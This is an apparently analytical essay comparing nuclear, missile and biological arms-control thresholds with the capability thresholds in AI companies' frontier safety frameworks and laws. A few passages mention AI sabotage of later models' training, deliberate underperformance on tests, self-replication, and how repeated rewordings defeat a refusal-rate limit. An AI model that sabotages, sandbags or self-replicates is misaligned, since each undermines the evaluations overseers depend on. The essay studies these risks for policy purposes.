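An advisory group proposed numbers for these inspection goals in 1977, and the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines (Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, considers the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eight times too high. The council estimates that a country with advanced skills could get a one-kiloton explosion from 1 kilogram of plutonium, and one with basic skills could get 20 kilotons from 6 kilograms. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms in its own work. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the IAEA has not adopted that figure because halving its own would require about twice as many inspections, and the agency is already short of money.

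The agency pairs each quantity with a time. It estimates that a prepared country could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, but it aims to detect a diversion of unused plutonium within a month. Cochran objects that a month is longer than the bomb-maker needs, and that even a month's warning would be too short for diplomacy.

Measurement error is another problem. A small plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year handles about 800 kilograms of plutonium, and its accounts are typically off by 0.5 to 1 percent, which is 4 to 8 kilograms, or up to one significant quantity. At a plant ten times larger, several bombs' worth could go missing each year without exceeding the normal error.

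The 20 percent line for uranium enrichment originally came with a limit on quantity. In 1954 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory studied which uranium a foreign country could turn into a bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that no amount of uranium enriched to less than 10 percent could make a bomb, but that a sufficient quantity enriched to between 10 and 20 percent could. It still allowed exports up to 20 percent, partly to keep reactors cheap, provided the amounts stayed small. Officials later dropped the quantity condition but kept the percentage, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). During the Cold War both superpowers also ignored the percentage and sent reactors fuelled with weapon-grade uranium to about forty countries. The United States revived the limit for new exports after India's first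 nuclear test in 1974.

Reactor designers now want hundreds or thousands of kilograms of fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, just under the 20 percent line. In *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) estimate that 1,000 kilograms or less of this fuel could produce an explosion as large as Hiroshima's, and that a practical weapon becomes possible above about 12 percent. They recommend a limit of 10 to 12 percent for power reactors. The American Nuclear Society called a unilateral US change ill considered and accused them of fixing the outcome of a review in advance. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the relevant calculations are classified, but if Kemp and colleagues are right, generations of engineers have mistaken an administrative compromise for a physical boundary.

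In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran and six world powers started from the outcome they cared about, breakout time. Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned its limits. It excludes the time needed to build the bomb. American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months and wanted at least a year, long enough to detect an attempt to build a bomb and respond.

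Three limits together meant that Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of it (weighed as uranium hexafluoride gas), and run no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Starting from natural uranium, it takes about 5,600 units to produce enough for one bomb, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90 percent. Starting from the permitted stockpile would save roughly 950 units, leaving 4,650. If each old centrifuge does 0.9 units a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550, so the remaining work would take about a year.

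The low cap mattered because most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent is done at low enrichment levels. The table gives the share of that work already complete at lower levels, assuming the process starts with natural uranium and leaves waste with 0.3 percent uranium-235.

| Enrichment level | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|
| 3.67% | 59% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |

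Uranium enriched to 20 percent has already undergone nearly nine tenths of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, though a newspaper reader might think it was less than a quarter of the way there. AI test scores could mislead in the same way, because nobody knows whether a model that scores 60 percent on a test of dangerous skills is close to being useful to an attacker or far from it.

IAEA inspectors checked the limits with cameras, seals and regular access, and reported that Iran was keeping to them, but the United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran exceeded the stockpile and enrichment limits in July 2019 and began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. By June 2025, just before Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level, or more than ten significant quantities. The thresholds were measurable and derived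 from a clear purpose, but this did not keep the United States in the deal or Iran within the limits.

### Counting what satellites could see

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a five-year agreement in 1972 that froze the numbers of American and Soviet missile launchers. Each country feared the other's warheads, but satellites couldn't see how many were inside a missile's nose cone. They could photograph silos and submarines, so the negotiators counted silos and submarine launch tubes. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads while the number of launchers stayed within the limits.

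The second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, dealt with this through a type rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The rule deliberately overcounted. At two Soviet bases, silos for single-warhead missiles looked too much like those for multiple-warhead missiles, so the treaty counted them all as holding multiple-warhead missiles. The treaty also required bombers that carried cruise missiles to differ visibly from similar ones that did not, in ways that affected what the aircraft could do.

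The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 "accountable" warheads. The negotiators gave each type of missile an agreed number of warheads, and inspectors could open a few missiles a year to check that none carried more. The treaty deliberately undercounted bombers, at least in part because the negotiators wanted to favour them over fast missiles. Bombers take hours to arrive, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead even if it could carry more than a dozen bombs, and an American bomber with up to 20 cruise missiles counted as ten. Real arsenals could therefore be well above 6,000 warheads.

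New START, which took effect in 2011, came closer to counting the actual number of deployed warheads. Each side declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile, and inspectors chose a missile and counted the objects under its covers. But each bomber still counted as one warhead, however many it carried. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The more accurate count required on-site inspections and ended with them, but either country can still count silos by satellite.

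Developers release many versions of an AI model, some with safeguards and some with extra training for particular tasks. Applying the type rule, a regulator could treat every version as having the strongest dangerous capability that anyone has demonstrated in a model built on the same base. That would sometimes be unfair to the developer of a harmless version, but developers couldn't escape the threshold by submitting their weakest version for testing.

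### The missile export line

In 1987 the G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, which now has 35 members. They wanted to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon, so they set a threshold at systems able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The weight was roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance was about what an attacker would need in the regional conflicts covering the smallest areas.

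Members agreed to a "strong presumption" against exporting items above the line, which are called Category I items. The commitment is political, there are no inspectors, and each government decides on its own exports.

The founders were thinking of rockets and cruise missiles, but by the 2010s large surveillance and strike drones also met the definition. In 2018 the United States proposed treating drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive Category II items. Changes need consensus, and after two years some members still objected. In July 2020 the Trump administration said it would apply the change to its own exports anyway, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, wrote it into regulations in January 2021.

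Ford (2020), then the responsible assistant secretary of state, gave the official defence in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. Ford argued that slow drones were poor vehicles for nuclear weapons and that the old threshold gave the market to less careful sellers outside the regime. Ford also insisted that the policy fitted the guidelines, because a presumption that nobody can rebut is a prohibition. More generally, Ford thought that standards based on "fixed technological parameters" become outdated, and that in cyberspace it was better to define irresponsible conduct by its effects.

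Critics saw a commercial motive for the change. Kimball (2020) noted in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* that it followed years of lobbying by American weapons manufacturers, and the Congressional Research Service (2021) reported concern about weakening standards that observers widely regard as effective. In September 2025 the United States went further and began to review drone exports much as it reviews sales of crewed fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025) wrote in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that this could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 large drones.

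Ford had a point about the technology, since range and payload are poor guides to whether a slow aircraft could get a nuclear weapon past air defences. But the United States kept the thresholds of 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms and changed the consequence of exceeding them, which it could do without anyone else's consent. A drafter who protects only the number leaves the consequence open to this kind of change.

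### A ban without a number

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes such as vaccine research. Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion. A flask of anthrax may be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on how its owner intends to use it.

A limit in grams would make little sense for germs, because they reproduce. A laboratory could grow a weapon from one legal vial in days or weeks, and a vaccine manufacturer may have good reason to grow large quantities. A list of banned germs would leave out any that scientists later discovered or engineered, whereas the purpose test has covered half a century of genetic engineering without an amendment.

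The Biological Weapons Convention's weakness is verification. It has no inspectorate, and a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, partly under cover of civilian research. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would put business and defence secrets at risk without catching violators.

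Inspectors might not have settled the question anyway. They could have found fermenters and dangerous cultures in a Soviet laboratory, but legitimate laboratories have those too, and whether they violate the convention depends on their intended use. A purpose test works best where investigators can read documents and question staff, and a government with something to hide will not allow that.

### Schelling and conspicuous lines

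The economist Thomas Schelling offered a theory of why some limits last. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose noon at Grand Central Station, not because it had any special merit as a meeting place, but because they expected the other person to think of it too. Such a solution is now called a Schelling point or focal point.

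Schelling applied the idea to war. Two enemies who want to limit a conflict often can't negotiate, so each has to guess where the other will stop. "No poison gas" is an obvious stopping place. "Some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom, and the two sides are unlikely to guess the same answers. If one side goes slightly over a limit set at some point on a scale, the excess also seems too small to fight about, and there is no obvious place to stop next. Going from none to some, by contrast, is a change in kind that everyone notices. Schelling thought this was why the line between nuclear and conventional weapons mattered even for a nuclear weapon smaller than the largest conventional bombs.

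Nuclear testing gives the theory mixed support. The 150-kiloton limit was arbitrary, yet both governments said they were observing it for the 14 years before it took legal force, and the best evidence suggests that they did. Schelling's argument is strongest where the parties can't talk. Once they have signed a text, the agreed number is conspicuous because it is in the text. Compliance was also easier because neither side badly needed larger tests by then, and the two had agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

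A limit of zero has since done better at stopping tests altogether. North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion between 1999 and 2025, although the 1996 treaty banning all tests had not come into force. But a limit of zero is harder to verify than one of 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that monitoring becomes much more difficult below one or two kilotons, where a tester can muffle an explosion in an underground cavity. A limit of zero also requires a definition of "explosion". The United States has accused Russia of experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which Russia denies, and part of the dispute is over whether such experiments count as explosions.

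The 20 percent enrichment line shows that a conspicuous threshold can last even if it is set at the wrong level. The number is round, everyone in the industry knows it, and governments returned to it after ignoring it for years. Its familiarity makes it stable, but also hard to lower to 12 percent.

After the United States left the agreement, Iran raised its enrichment from 3.67 to 4.5 percent and then to 20 and 60. This looks like the slide that Schelling predicted, but because it followed the American withdrawal, it is weak evidence that the choice of number was to blame. Zero enrichment would have been a more conspicuous limit, but it was of little use as a focal point because Iran rejected it despite years of American demands.

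The biological weapons ban is the strongest evidence from arms control that a categorical line is not enough. The ban is absolute, and no government openly claims a right to such weapons. Yet the Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale because nobody could see inside the laboratories. Schelling's argument concerns conduct that both sides can observe, and a conspicuous line makes a breach embarrassing only if others find out about it. Even an open breach may go unpunished, as when the United States declared a red line on Syrian chemical weapons and did not respond with force in 2013.

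For AI, the experience of arms control favours red lines such as "no self-replication without human approval" over a cap on a test score, provided outsiders can find out whether a model has replicated. If a numerical limit is unavoidable, drafters should write it into a joint text and agree in advance how to treat cases where a model exceeds it slightly or by accident.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

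The closest parallel is in measurement. Testers infer an AI model's capability from its performance on stand-in tasks, much as seismologists inferred the yield of nuclear tests from ground motion, and a conversion that works in one case may not work in another. A test that works well on one company's models may underrate another's because the testers don't know how to get those models to perform at their best. Experience with arms control suggests calibrating the test on cases where the answer is known, starting checks well below the limit, and publishing the expected error before anyone has a result to defend. It also suggests that the people who set the correction should be separate from those with a stake in the result.

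Negotiators chose 150 kilotons because both militaries could accept it, and the IAEA keeps 8 kilograms partly because a lower figure would cost more. AI companies and governments will also be tempted to choose a threshold that doesn't disrupt anyone's plans.

The comparison with arms control fails first because AI models are easy to copy. Plutonium is scarce and hard to make, and if someone steals 8 kilograms, an inventory check may reveal the loss. An AI model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, and anyone who has the file can make more copies at almost no cost. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can count or recall the copies, even under a treaty. A limit on AI capability therefore has to take effect before the model spreads, whereas a limit on missiles can still help after a country has built a hundred of them.

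Copying has one advantage for inspectors. Nobody can test the same bomb twice, but a developer can give an inspector an exact copy of a model, on a secure computer, to test as many times as necessary. The inspector still has to confirm that the copy matches the model the developer uses.

Capability also has no physical signature. Seismic stations can detect a 150-kiloton explosion and satellites can count silos, but a model that can design a pathogen looks the same from outside as one that can't. The chips, buildings and electricity used for training are visible, which is why many proposals for AI treaties begin with them and why governments set export thresholds for chips. But these measure only what goes into training, and a developer with better methods can get more capability from the same chips. The 1972 limits on missile launchers had a similar weakness, because they left the United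 States and the Soviet Union free to put more warheads on each missile.

A model's capability, unlike the yield of a past explosion, can also rise after testing, because users may find better ways to prompt it, connect it to new tools or train it further. Nuclear limits have a mild version of this problem. Kemp and colleagues note that weapon design software has spread since officials settled on 20 percent. For AI the change can come within months, so a model that was truly below the line when tested may since have crossed it.

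The last difference is that useful and dangerous abilities overlap in AI. Ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 3 to 5 percent, can't sustain a nuclear explosion, so the nuclear industry could grow for decades under an enrichment limit that kept it away from weapons. AI may have no such gap between useful and dangerous levels of capability. The knowledge of virology that helps a student make a vaccine may help someone else make a weapon, and a model that finds security holes for a defender also finds them for an attacker. A capability limit low enough to prevent most of the danger would then also give up much of the benefit.

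In this respect AI is closest to biology, where governments gave up on quantities and based the rules on purpose instead. But a model has no single purpose, because millions of people use it for different ends. A purpose test could govern what a developer trains a model to do or what a customer does with it, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide whether a general-purpose model is safe to release. For that, the regulator still needs some measure of what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

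## The thresholds in today's frontier safety frameworks and laws

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have largely left developers to measure capability, so most of today's working thresholds are in frontier safety frameworks. These are published policies in which companies say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Twenty companies have made the Seoul promise to publish one. Twelve policies existed by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

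The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind matter most because these companies build the most capable models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2025. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In its own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the document. It was still applying the existing thresholds in September, when it designated its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*). OpenAI described its safeguards again in November, in *Managing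 frontier AI risk*, but does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December.

### Three companies side by side

The table paraphrases the three companies' main thresholds. Some are based on an ability of the model, some on uplift to the people using it, and some on an outcome in the world. The Google DeepMind entries follow version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025. Version 3.1 merged two risk areas and added a new kind of level, the "tracked capability level", to some risk areas.

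| Company and level | What counts as crossing | What it names | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | | | |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Uplift | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Stands in for a scarce, world-leading specialist on a well-funded team | Ability | The best AI models of 2023 |
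| OpenAI, High | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Uplift | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Uplift or ability | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift and outcome | No generative AI |
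| **Cyberattacks** | | | |
| Anthropic | No threshold | – | – |
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice | Ability | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Ability | Not stated |
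| Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift and outcome | No generative AI |
| **AI research** | | | |
| Anthropic | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed because of AI | Ability or outcome | Its own staff; the expected pace and the fastest earlier one |
| OpenAI, High | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Uplift | Its researchers in 2024 |
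| OpenAI, Critical | Is a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months | Ability or outcome | The pace of 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates the work of any AI research team at Google at similar cost | Outcome or ability | The historical pace; Google's own teams |

Similar biological thresholds assume people with different levels of training. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of basic technical training. G42's policy refers to someone with "only introductory biology experience". Microsoft uses four levels. It rates a model High if it gives a science graduate meaningful help with a known weapon, and Critical, the top level, only if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. A model that helped graduates but not beginners could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold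 and stay below Microsoft's top level.

The baseline matters just as much. Suppose 5 in 100 novices complete a stand-in task with the tools of 2021, and each year's best model helps another 5 succeed. After three years, 20 in 100 succeed. The uplift is then 15 in 100 measured against 2021, but only 5 in 100 each year measured against the previous year's model, which might never seem large enough to act on. OpenAI's fixed date avoids this problem, but testers have to recreate the conditions of 2021. That is getting harder because an ordinary search engine now returns answers written by AI, so a control group limited to the tools of 2021 would need something like an archived internet.

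Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is based on what a skilled team, rather than a novice, could do with the model. The team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and the model crosses the threshold if it lets them do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. The weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. This threshold is unusually specific about who the attackers are and what they lack. It is also very hard to test, because nobody can run a trial in which volunteers design such a weapon, and there are few specialists to compare the model with.

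Cyber thresholds should be easier to measure, since testers can have a model attack a copy of a computer network and see whether it gets in, without needing human volunteers. But applying OpenAI's threshold still requires deciding what counts as "reasonably hardened" and how many systems are "many". Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks. The company says its policy focuses on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that it deals with other risks elsewhere.

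### Measuring the speed of AI research

The thresholds for automated AI research contain the most numbers. Anthropic counts a model as able to replace its researchers only if it could do so at no more than five times a competitive cost. Its alternative test is a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the doubled rate means achieving that in one year.

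OpenAI's fivefold speed-up is a far more demanding threshold than Anthropic's. By Anthropic's arithmetic, a fivefold speed-up lasting a year would produce a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. The comparison is rough because the companies measure progress differently, but a developer whose progress tripled because of AI would exceed Anthropic's threshold and remain well short of OpenAI's Critical level.

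A threshold based on pace also gives a late warning, because it is met only after progress has sped up. OpenAI calls its speed-up test a "lagging indicator", and the speed-up has to be sustainable "for several months". If that means three months, the company would have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 rate before the test was met. The other half of the threshold, a superhuman research scientist, is supposed to provide the earlier warning, but the framework gives no number for it.

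Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the earlier pace, not with what would have happened without AI. Suppose chip shortages halved the rate of progress while AI tools doubled it again. The observed pace would be unchanged, and Anthropic says it would not treat the threshold as crossed, because there would be a strong argument that the trend would continue rather than accelerate. That is defensible for a threshold meant to catch runaway improvement. But a company could then depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold, and would cross it very quickly if the shortage suddenly ended. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had already said that ruling out a crossing of the threshold's previous version required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

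A threshold for self-replication is largely missing from these policies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has one, although both the IDAIS scientists and the Global Call for AI Red Lines include self-replication on their lists. OpenAI treats autonomous replication as a "research category", along with nuclear weapons and the deliberate underperformance of models on tests. Research categories do not meet its criteria for formal tracking, which require a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Magic, a small developer of coding models, does include autonomous replication in its policy.

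Anthropic also has a threshold that depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately capable of acting on their own and of subterfuge. The concern is sabotage, such as tampering with the training of later models. The same model could be below the threshold at one company and above it at another that gives it more access. This makes the threshold more meaningful, but testers can't apply it by examining the model alone.

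### What the companies have to do

Under its framework, OpenAI may not release a model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It must also protect the model against theft. Before using a model rated High in cybersecurity at large scale inside the company, OpenAI must add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. A High rating in AI research requires only security controls.

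At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI controls when the halt ends, because it ends once the company has written the standard. OpenAI then has a separate duty to have safeguards that meet this standard during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online post, objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

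Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, if a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it before release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the latest version as an improvement, particularly for its tracked levels and stricter security standard. It finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

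Anthropic separates its own commitments from its recommendations for all developers. For known biological and chemical weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include filters on conversations, checks on trusted users and measures against theft. For novel weapons, it promises to extend those protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter, and it says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It says developers should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For novel weapons, that would probably require security at about the fourth level of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND.

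The company argues that risk depends on what all developers do. It says that if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advances, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument has force, but any competitor can make it, and no developer would pause if they all acted on it.

Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In the other, it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can show they have contained the risk, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross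 the automated-research threshold. Anthropic's biological thresholds are therefore not red lines. They trigger safeguards, but no level of biological capability obliges the company to stop, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

### What twelve policies have in common

METR counted how many of the twelve policies contained each of nine elements. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Eleven covered protection of the model against theft. Nine had capability thresholds; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. Nine specified when the company would stop a release, and eight specified when it would stop development. Only seven committed the company to full elicitation. The policies of Magic and xAI had thresholds but no such commitment, so they would allow a model to pass on the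 basis of a weak test.

These counts record whether an element is present, not how strong it is. They also go out of date quickly. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was written before the company made its promises to delay depend on what competitors do.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the quality of the same number of frameworks against 65 criteria they based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

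Quantitative limits were among the weakest areas. Almost no company had defined a quantitative risk tolerance, such as the highest yearly probability it would accept of causing a given number of deaths. Companies also generally did not specify the capability at which they would pause development. The low scores are partly due to the criteria used. Established industries can estimate the probability of an accident from long records of failures, but AI developers have no such records for engineered pandemics, and inventing a probability to satisfy the criterion would not make a company safer. The lack of records does not explain the lack of pause thresholds, however, because a company can say what would make it stop without knowing how likely a disaster is.

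### Other ways to draw the line

xAI has used numbers where most companies use words. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set a limit on how often a model may answer "restricted" questions, such as those about making biological weapons, of fewer than 1 in 20. It also required a model to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a public test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Anyone can check a score against these limits. But according to the framework's opening, they are thresholds that xAI "may utilize", and it is hard to see why a model that lies in 49 cases out of 100 should pass.

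Magic's 2024 policy required the company to begin a full set of dangerous-capability tests if a model scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming problems. Programming skill is a poor measure of danger, but the score only had to indicate when closer examination was worthwhile. An error would lead to unnecessary testing or delay, but would not by itself cause a dangerous model to be released.

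The Meta framework that METR compared in 2025 starts from the harm instead. It lists catastrophic outcomes, then the scenarios that could lead to each one. One outcome is the spread of known medium-impact biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. One of its scenarios is that small groups of such people become able to carry out complex laboratory procedures consistently. A model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Meta must then stop development if it can't reduce the risk.

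Naming the scenario shows why the threshold matters and which steps testers should examine. The word "uniquely" is the weak point, because it could mean that nothing else already available would enable the scenario. On that reading, once one company has released a dangerous model, another company's equally dangerous model is no longer unique. A fixed baseline like OpenAI's would prevent that reading.

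The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. For each danger, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for risk it treats as intolerable. A developer may release a model that is below both lines and monitor it as usual. If the model is between the lines, the developer has to strengthen safeguards and control who can use it. If the model is beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both. The laboratory tested a range of models in 2025, and some crossed yellow lines but none crossed a red one.

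The yellow line triggers checks well before the limit that matters, as the 35-kiloton inspection limit did in the nuclear test treaty. It also gives the developer time to prepare safeguards, which may take months to build. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to supplement its automated-research threshold with earlier or more easily measured ones that carry lighter duties, but it has not yet done so.

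### How laws define severe harm

The laws use exact numbers mainly to define whom they cover and how much harm counts as severe. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵. Both numbers measure training computation rather than dangerous capabilities. For capabilities, the California law requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their own thresholds.

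New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended law is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Text | People harmed | Money lost | Further conditions |
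|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | One incident, involving weapons help, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or loss of control |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | $1 billion or more | Mass-casualty weapons, or criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention |
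| EU, AI Act | No number | No number | Significant effect on the EU market through the model's reach, or through harm to health, safety, rights or society |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| Anthropic | No number | No number | Harms such as "existential threats" or the destabilisation of global systems |

A death count specifies how large a harm must be, but not how likely. California's law refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to such an incident. One official might consider an annual chance of 1 in 100 material, while another might set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. They could therefore disagree about whether a model poses a material risk of catastrophe, even with the same definition of catastrophe.

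OpenAI's documents show how loosely a harm figure can be connected to a capability threshold. To comply with the California law and the EU's rules, the company wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. It leaves out the serious injuries that the California law also counts. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the number of deaths at least forty times higher. Yet the biological capabilities in the top two of the second policy's three tiers match the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical levels almost word for word. It is more likely that OpenAI judged which capabilities would be alarming and attached the harm figures separately than that it derived the thresholds from those figures, because a much lower harm figure should have produced lower thresholds.

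The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose models comes closest to requiring a well-specified line. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. They must define "systemic risk tiers" for each risk and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, though signatories may add other measures such as estimates of risk. They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

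The companies choose the tiers and have interpreted "measurable" loosely. OpenAI says its biological tiers quantify what a model can do, but it describes them with phrases such as "minor uplift" and "meaningful counterfactual assistance" rather than numbers. The company has chosen scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a tier, but the descriptions don't include them. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, and it argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

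The Code's requirement for an unreached tier can be hard to meet. OpenAI's highest cyber tier has the same wording as the Critical level that Astra met. If Astra is in that tier, OpenAI needs a fourth tier to satisfy the Code, and would have to describe a cyber capability worse than breaking into many well-defended critical systems without human help. The rule ensures that a company always has a tier its models haven't reached, but it also lets the company keep adding tiers above a model that has already reached the level it once called critical.

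### A vague line and an exact one

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions both aim to keep weapons knowledge from people who would misuse it, but they fail in opposite ways.

OpenAI's threshold does poorly on measurability. As with any pathogen red line, each team of testers must choose its own novices and tasks, and for this one they must also reconstruct the tools available in 2021. The threshold does well on meaning because it stays close to the harm and because crossing it blocks the model's release until safeguards exist. OpenAI can fix part of the measurement problem without changing the threshold's purpose by publishing the stand-in tasks, the type of volunteer and the rise in success rate that it would treat as meaningful.

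xAI's limit is easy to measure. Testers ask a fixed set of questions, count the answers and divide. Two teams with the same questions and the same rules for what counts as an answer should get nearly the same result. The link to harm is much weaker, because this is a line on behaviour, and a model that could guide a novice through every step would pass if it usually refused.

Even as a measure of refusals, 1 in 20 gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, after 20 attempts and 92 percent after 50. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may block a user who keeps asking, so the true figures could be higher or lower. But a stricter percentage alone would not fix the limit. At 1 in 100, someone who tried 100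 times would still have a 63 percent chance of getting an answer under the same assumption. To track the danger, the limit would have to be based on how many determined people eventually get useful help, which brings back the questions about volunteers and tasks that an exact number seemed to make unnecessary.

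## What to measure: computation, test scores, uplift or expected harm

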